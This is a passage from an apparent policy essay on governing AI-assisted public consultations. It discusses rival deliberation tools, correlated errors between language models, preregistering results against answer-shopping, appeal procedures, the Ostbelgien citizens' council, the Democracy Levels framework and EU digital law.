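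Rival networks also struggle because a network is more useful when more people are on it, so people may stay on a platform they dislike. TheWrap's *Bluesky’s Post-Election Boom Is Fading. Is Its Culture Playing a Role?* reports estimates that Bluesky's app had 10.4 million monthly users in June 2026, down 27.2 per cent in a year, while X had 302 million, down 3 per cent. Bluesky's culture may also have put people off. The company says its usage is stabilising.

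This network effect is weaker for a single consultation, because the council invites the participants and can send them to any tool. It is stronger for a standing platform, where residents have built up contacts, and for a negotiation tool, which both sides have to use. A council that offers two tools can avoid Bluesky's problem with defaults by giving them equal space on the opening page or by randomly assigning each person to one.

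### Who supplies deliberation tools

The market looks varied. Non-profits maintain Polis and Decidim, while companies such as Delib and Go Vocal sell platforms to public bodies. Remesh, which has raised more than $40 million, sells to businesses as well as governments. Google, Microsoft and the British government, which built Consult, all have teams working on such tools. The Carnegie Endowment calls the wider field of projects on AI and democracy "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

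Governments still get most of their public input from surveys and focus groups run by large, established firms. These firms can also buy newcomers, as the polling company YouGov did with Yabble in 2024. Small non-profits depend on grants and struggle to keep a technical team together because public contracts are so irregular.

Weinberg argues that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control the infrastructure these tools depend on. A supplier may close a product or change its terms or algorithms without asking the public bodies that use it. Weinberg adds that public bodies have too few technical staff to hold suppliers to account, and that they routinely waive or neglect their right to audit.

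Tools depend on a few model providers mainly for summarising, drafting, translating and sorting open comments. Counting votes, grouping participants as Polis does, and applying a rule such as Schulze or bridging need only ordinary software that a council could run itself.

Rival brands may therefore rent the same model. According to The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026), the team behind Bluesky has built an app that uses Anthropic's Claude models to create a feed from a user's written description. Users who switch to such a feed gain control over what they see but come to depend on Anthropic. A model with public weights reduces this dependence because a council can keep running its copy after the developer withdraws the model, though the copy keeps any slant it had.

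Weinberg wants governments, foundations and international bodies to fund open platforms jointly, so that their survival doesn't depend on a company's commercial decisions. Volunteers can't always keep such services running. The developer of one of Bluesky's most widely used feed tools told Zhou and colleagues that about 150 donors had once covered most of the server costs, but that costs rose too far when usage surged around the US elections.

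Public funding creates its own risk of capture, since a ministry that pays for the only open platform can influence it. It would be safer to pay through a body that doesn't commission consultations, and to support at least two platforms that can read each other's files.

### When two systems share a bias

Suppose two AI tools separately check a consultation report against the comments behind it, and each overlooks a real tilt 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both overlook it 20 per cent of the time, and the second tool adds only cost. In general, if *c* is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both overlook the tilt is

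0.04 + 0.16 × *c*

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12 per cent, three times the figure for independent tools.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

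A commissioner therefore can't assume that a different brand will make different mistakes, but may be able to measure the difference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the same 100 open-ended questions and compared the answers by compressing them, much as a computer zips a file. If *C* is a text's compressed size, the distance between two texts is

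(*C* of both together − the smaller *C*) ÷ the larger *C*

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately. If they compress to 130 together, they share many patterns and the distance is (130 − 100) ÷ 120, or 0.25. If they compress to 200 together, the distance is (200 − 100) ÷ 120, or 0.83. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that depended only on how often each character appeared.

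The study compared these distances with the models' mistakes on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar text scored 0.167 for shared mistakes. The pairs with the least similar text scored 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. When pairs were sorted by how much their answers differed in meaning, the two groups scored almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). So two tools whose summaries sound different may not check each other well. But the study used questions with correct answers, and shared political slant may behave differently.

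Summaries from different systems can also share faults. All 18 models in Zhu and colleagues' study neglected minority opinions, so agreement between two systems is weaker evidence than disagreement. A commissioner who runs two tools therefore still needs people to read a sample of the comments.

### Shopping for an answer

Rival systems also give a dishonest commissioner more chances to get the answer it wants. Suppose a ministry hopes to hear that residents support housing, and each of five tools has a 30 per cent chance of reporting this from the same comments. If the tools are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The ministry could publish that report without mentioning the others. Greater differences between the tools make their biases easier to detect, but also help a ministry that hides results.

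The commissioner can remedy this by committing, before any comments arrive, to publish every result. The commitment should name the tools, their versions and settings, and the number of runs. Each supplier should send its results to the commissioner and an independent body at the same time, and the published record should include failed runs. The commissioner may add a tool later, but should give a reason and mark its result as a late addition. In the example, readers would typically see that one or two of the five reports favoured housing.

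A ministry could still test the tools privately on an old consultation and commission only those whose results favour its position. To prevent this, an outside body could choose the second tool, or pick it at random from all qualified suppliers.

### When the results don't match

Two honest systems can give incompatible results. A tool that applies plurality to the hundred residents' rankings will report housing, and one that applies Borda will report the park. If nobody has the authority to choose between them, each side can claim that its result is the real one, and the council can ignore both.

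The commissioner should therefore choose the aggregation rule beforehand and have both systems apply it, so that any remaining difference comes from the software or its settings. For summaries, the organisers can publish both instead of picking one, list the claims that appear in only one, and ask people to check those claims against the comments. If this doesn't resolve a disagreement that affects the decision, a body named in advance should rule on it.

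Using rival systems is harder in negotiations, because a mediator helps partly by giving both sides one proposal to settle on. If one mediator proposes Deal 1, worth 8 to side A and 3 to side B, and another proposes Deal 3, worth 3 to A and 8 to B, each side has a reason to hold out for the deal that favours it. The parties should agree before the talks on how to choose between two proposals, for example by taking the one with the larger product of gains and tossing a coin if the products are equal. Without such a rule, a second mediator could make them less likely to reach any deal.

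## Giving participants power to challenge and change the system

Rival systems help people who can leave. When a council consults on what to build on an empty site, most residents can't usefully leave, because the council will make the decision whichever tool they use. They need what Hirschman called voice, the ability to push for change from within, and a right to complain gives them little of it unless somebody has a duty to answer.

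### Four things people can contest

Participants may want to correct how a tool represented them, challenge a result, change a rule or remove the operator. Each of these needs a procedure that specifies who decides, by when, and what the remedy is. The table shows how a city might do this, with illustrative deadlines.

| What people can do | Who decides | By when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct how the tool represented them | The operator's staff, then an outside reviewer | 7 days, and before officials receive the summary | The operator corrects the summary and records the change |
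| Challenge a result | A reviewer independent of the council and the operator | 30 days after publication, and before the council votes | The operator repeats the faulty stage, or the reviewer withdraws the result |
| Change a rule | A citizens' panel and the council together | Before the next consultation opens | The new rule applies from then on |
| Remove the operator | The council, at its own or the panel's request | 60 days after the request | The contract ends and the operator hands over the records |

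Enríquez and colleagues say participants should be able to flag misrepresentation, but a flag achieves little if the operator can ignore it. The procedure should therefore specify what happens when the operator doesn't answer in time. For example, if the operator misses the seven-day deadline, the participant's own words could go into the report beside the summary, which would give the operator a reason to respond.

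The operator should also publish how many complaints it receives and from which groups. Suppose it corrects 50 misfiled comments, 45 of them from people who wrote in non-standard English. That pattern suggests that the software also misfiled comments whose authors never checked, which would justify challenging the result. Few participants could prove such a fault themselves, so the reviewer needs the power to order tests at the operator's expense.

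### A citizens' council with a permanent place in law

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, or Ostbelgien, has about 80,000 inhabitants and a parliament that makes law on matters such as health and education. On 25 February 2019 the parliament voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council. The council has 24 members, drawn by lot from former members of citizens' assemblies, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). It picks a topic and convenes a new assembly to write recommendations. Each assembly has 25 to 50 members, also drawn by lot, according to *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (2023).

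The council then checks what the politicians do with the recommendations. Parliament and ministers may refuse them but must give reasons. During the debate on the law, the regional party Vivant Ostbelgien (2019) objected that this right of refusal showed who wanted to keep the power.

In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues sorted the official responses to the first two assemblies, on care and on inclusive education.

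| Response | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Described as existing already | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Politicians accepted 8 of the 44 recommendations in full. Some of those matched reforms that the government was already planning, so the assemblies had less influence than this count suggests. Major changes to a recommendation could also replace what citizens wanted. The care assembly asked for several kinds of nursing training that students could easily move between, but the government proposed easier entry for people who already had a lower qualification in care.

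Carnegie UK lists more substantial results since then, including easier access to low-income housing and seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities. In 2022, an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. Schools elsewhere in Belgium were banning phones at about the same time, so the assemblies may not have been the only cause.

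The citizens have less control over the process than the law suggests. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an assembly words its own question and selects the experts it hears. But Gebauer and colleagues, who attended the first two assemblies, saw members rely heavily on a hired moderator and on the permanent secretary, an employee of the parliament. The secretary drew up the shortlists of experts, almost all of them local. After the pandemic interrupted the meetings, the moderator summarised the progress so far and set the agenda, concentrating on the experts' points and generally disregarding the citizens' own.

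Higher-level rules also limit the council's agenda. Bürgerdialog's *Themenaufruf*, or call for topics, is for problems with several possible solutions and excludes yes-or-no questions. These criteria suit an assembly that has to write recommendations, but they make it harder to ask whether the government should do something at all.

The parliament has also changed the agenda rules. Topics from the public originally needed 100 signatures, which few obtained, so the amended law dropped that requirement. It also gave a role to the parliament's Bureau, where the parties set the parliamentary agenda. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (*The Ostbelgien Model*, 2025) say that at least one chosen topic should now come from the Bureau. Pesch, reporting for the regional broadcaster, says only that the Bureau may propose topics and that the council chooses from three proposals. Velghe and colleagues say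 the Bureau's role could let citizens advise on laws the parliament is about to make, but they warn that the parliament's control over the agenda needs watching.

The Parliament of the German-speaking Community can also take a long time to answer an assembly's recommendations. It received the sixth assembly's recommendations on 19 November 2024, and the full chamber finished with them on 30 March 2026, according to its log of committee business, *Ausschuss II*. The first responses come sooner. Committees met on 4 March 2026 to discuss their position on the seventh assembly's recommendations from November 2025 (Parliament of the German-speaking Community, 2026).

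Some members of the first council resigned after meeting an official whom they found "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage". Politicians accused them in parliament of giving up, but afterwards invited the council to committee meetings more often. Council members now regularly meet ministers, which the original law didn't require. The law requires the parliament to keep holding assemblies, so the process doesn't depend on each new government's goodwill, though only the parliament can amend the law.

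### Decidim's users and its code

Decidim, the participation platform that began in Barcelona, gives people a say over the software. Anyone can propose and discuss changes on Metadecidim, a website that runs on Decidim. Members of a non-profit association elect the committee that coordinates the project. Organisations that adopt the platform accept a social contract that requires them to keep the code open and let people trace what happened to their proposals.

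This arrangement protects Decidim's users against a supplier that changes the code for its own benefit. It protects them less well against a city that runs its own copy, because the city still chooses the question, the moderators and what to do with the result. The people with the time and knowledge to discuss software are more likely to be developers and officials than ordinary residents. Decidim shows that a community can govern such software, but evidence of how often users have reversed a decision by the developers is hard to find, so it is unclear how well the community handles a serious conflict.

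### The Democracy Levels framework

Ostbelgien's citizens can choose a topic but can't bind the parliament. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for such differences, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a "unilateral authority", such as a company, makes every decision alone. At each higher level, a democratic process takes over one more role. The framework's running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

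| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | A panel writes the rules, which apply unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company can't veto the rules if they are feasible and within the panel's remit |
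| 4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as a plan to release a new model, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs the process | Democratic bodies decide when and how to hold such processes |

To place a laboratory's consultation on this scale, an auditor would need evidence from before it began. This would include a dated commitment to adopt the result, the grounds for a veto, and the event that triggers the next consultation. Ovadya and colleagues put both Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's exercise with Polis at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by setting rules in advance for merging, rewording, and accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and level 3 by also binding itself to adopt them.

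The levels measure only how much power has moved. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess the quality of a process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust. They warn that moving up a level too soon could bind an organisation to a bad decision. An organisation can use different levels for different subjects, or make a rule binding for only two years.

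The scale fits poorly when participants gain powers in a different order. Ostbelgien's council can start an assembly, a role that the framework adds at level 4, but the assembly's recommendations only inform the parliament, as at level 1. The level also reveals little about the question participants are asked. A company could reach level 3 by giving citizens a binding vote on a chatbot's tone, without letting them discuss anything important. An auditor should therefore report both the level and who decided what participants could discuss.

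### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a few of these rights. All but the smallest platforms must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. If a platform removes or hides someone's post, that person has at least six months to complain, and software alone can't decide the complaint. The largest platforms must assess "systemic risks", pay for an independent audit every year and give vetted researchers access to data. In 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

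The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect on different dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed some of them in July 2026.

| Duty under the AI Act | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for the most powerful | Applies since August 2025 |
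| Disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-written text on matters of public interest | Applies since August 2026 |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses, including systems intended to influence votes | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Safeguards for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to August 2028 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither law covers a model that subtly biases people's posts, or explanations of those posts. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date, but their main argument mostly holds. The high-risk category covers systems *intended* to influence votes, so it would miss an accidental bias even if its rules had not been postponed. The ban on manipulation, which they don't discuss, requires deceptive or subliminal techniques and significant harm, and a slight bias in a summary is unlikely to meet that test.

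The rules for the most powerful models leave slightly more room to treat biased editing as a systemic risk than Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest. Although they doubt that it qualifies, the legal definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, and, as they acknowledge, an accompanying recital mentions harmful bias. A regulator could try to use this wording but would have to show that the effect was large.

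The disclosure rule could apply to a council that publishes an AI-written summary of a consultation, because the summary informs the public on a matter of public interest. However, the council need not disclose the use of AI if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. When the rule does apply, readers learn that AI wrote the summary but not whose views it left out.

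Tsirtsis and colleagues have a weaker case against the Digital Services Act, where the gap is mostly in proof and enforcement. The law lists negative effects on "civic discourse" as a separate systemic risk and doesn't require the content to be false or illegal, so a regulator could treat biased explanations on X as a risk the company must reduce. The researchers accept this but say that research would first have to show a causal link, and they doubt that the EU will enforce the law firmly against American companies.

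The law offers less to individuals. The right to complain covers decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. If Grok gives a slanted explanation of someone's post, the platform hasn't restricted the post, so the author probably has no decision to challenge. The audit and risk duties don't apply to a consultation with a few thousand participants. Neither law lets participants change an aggregation rule or remove an operator, so a commissioner that wants to give them those powers must write the powers into its own rules and contracts.

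### Who designs the appeal?

Whoever writes the appeal procedure can steer results too. Suppose the council uses plurality voting, under which housing wins, and lets residents appeal only against counting errors. Residents then can't appeal on the grounds that the Borda count, under which the park wins, would have been fairer. The council could also appoint friendly reviewers or allow only three days for complaints. A second body to supervise the reviewers would have the same weakness, because somebody would have to design that as well.

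Letting residents vote on the rule doesn't solve this if they have already seen the rankings. Suppose they know that plurality would produce housing, Borda would produce the park, and two pairwise votes, with the market held back until the second, would produce the market. They will then support whichever rule produces the option they prefer. Plurality beats Borda 65 to 35, Borda beats the pairwise votes 75 to 25, and the pairwise votes beat plurality 60 to 40, so the residents' preferences over the rules form the same cycle as their preferences over the site. If they choose the rule before anyone knows the rankings, they can't easily tell which one would suit them, so they have more reason to choose one that seems fair.

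One reply to the regress is to divide the powers among separate bodies, so that nobody who words the question also picks the rule or hears the appeals. Steering a result then requires those bodies to cooperate. But one official, such as a mayor, may appoint all of them. Several vetoes can also block good changes as well as bad ones, so the existing system can survive because the bodies can't agree on how to repair it. If three bodies each wrongly block one good change in five, independently of one another, only 51 per cent of good changes get through.

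Choosing overseers by lot makes it hard for an operator to fill a panel with its friends. But newcomers depend on the permanent staff who brief them, as in Ostbelgien. Small panels can also leave out whole groups. If a tenth of a city's residents belong to a minority, a panel of 12 drawn purely at random has a 28 per cent chance of including none of them. Quotas help, but someone has to decide which groups get one.

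A city could instead require participants' consent to any rule change. This would stop an operator from rewriting the rules alone, but it would also make a bad first version hard to change, even for people who joined later and never accepted it. The consent rule needs a quorum and a fallback for when the quorum isn't met, and a company can set both in its own favour, as Facebook did.

Rules can also expire unless somebody renews them, which forces a regular review. But if expiry would end the whole complaints procedure, the body that drafts the renewal can offer a poor version and expect participants to accept it, just as voters may accept a school budget they dislike if rejecting it would leave schools with very little money. A new government could also let the procedure lapse. It is safer to keep an expired rule in place for a limited period while an independent body drafts a replacement.

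The last reply is to give the final say to an existing authority, such as an elected council or a court. Voters can remove councillors, and courts hear both sides and publish reasons. But the council may itself have wanted a particular result. A court will usually consider whether the council broke the law, and an unfair summary may be legal. A case can also take longer than the consultation. For global platforms, no elected body represents all the users.

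At the top level of the Democracy Levels framework, separate bodies check one another and decide together when and how to use democratic processes. Someone still has to set up the first of those bodies. A city can make this less dangerous by settling the structure before it knows which disputes will arise, publishing it, and having an existing office decide final appeals.

### Roles for one city consultation

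Suppose a city divides the work of its consultation about the empty site among five separate bodies. The elected council commissions and pays for the consultation. A citizens' panel of 24 residents, chosen by lot with quotas, sets the rules. A contractor operates the software. An ombudsman reviews the process. This official already handles complaints against the city, and the council can't dismiss them at will. A court makes the final decision on questions of law.

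| Choice | Who makes it | Who can veto or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Residents, in an open survey | The council, but only if the topic is outside its powers |
| Question and options | The panel; 200 residents can add an option | The ombudsman can return a leading question |
| Recruitment | A firm that the ombudsman hires | The panel can reject an unrepresentative sample |
| Aggregation rule | The panel, before voting opens | The council can object once before opening, and nobody can afterwards |
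| Moderation | The operator, under the panel's published policy | Two panel members, if an author appeals |
| Model, training data, prompt and summary | The operator, with test results | The panel can refuse the model, and the ombudsman can order a second summary |
| Updates during the consultation | Nobody, except for emergency repairs by the operator | A repair lapses after 14 days unless the ombudsman confirms it |
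| Certifying the result | The ombudsman, after hearing complaints | The court |
| Final decision on the site | The council, with reasons, within three months | The court on legality, and voters at the next election |
| Dismissing the operator | The council or two-thirds of the panel | The ombudsman can delay it until the records are safe |
| Changing these roles | The council and the panel together, between consultations | Either can refuse; the ombudsman reviews the roles every four years |

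Aachen, in Germany, already chooses the topics of its citizens' assembly in roughly this way. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*, residents choose from a list in an open online survey, and an advisory committee breaks ties. Open surveys attract organised campaigns, so a city could also ask a random sample of residents to choose from the same list and publish both results.

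The panel needs its own secretary and a small budget for outside advice. If the planning department supplied the secretary, the panel would probably hear mostly from the department's experts, much as Ostbelgien's assemblies heard from people on the secretary's list. Panel members should also spend their first session learning what the city has the power to do and what it already does. Gebauer and colleagues found that Ostbelgien's assemblies had no such briefing, which may explain why politicians could dismiss so many proposals as already in place.

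A mayor who wanted housing could still lobby the panel to choose plurality, but only before seeing any rankings. The mayor would need the ombudsman's agreement to replace the mediator model in the third week. The mayor could also persuade the council to ignore a vote for the park, but the council would have to do so publicly and give its reasons. This might still impose housing on residents, but they would know who was responsible.

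This structure costs more than buying a tool and trusting the supplier. A village choosing playground equipment could give the panel's work to five residents drawn by lot and share an ombudsman with neighbouring villages. It should still keep the operator from judging complaints about its own work, and set the aggregation rule before anyone votes.
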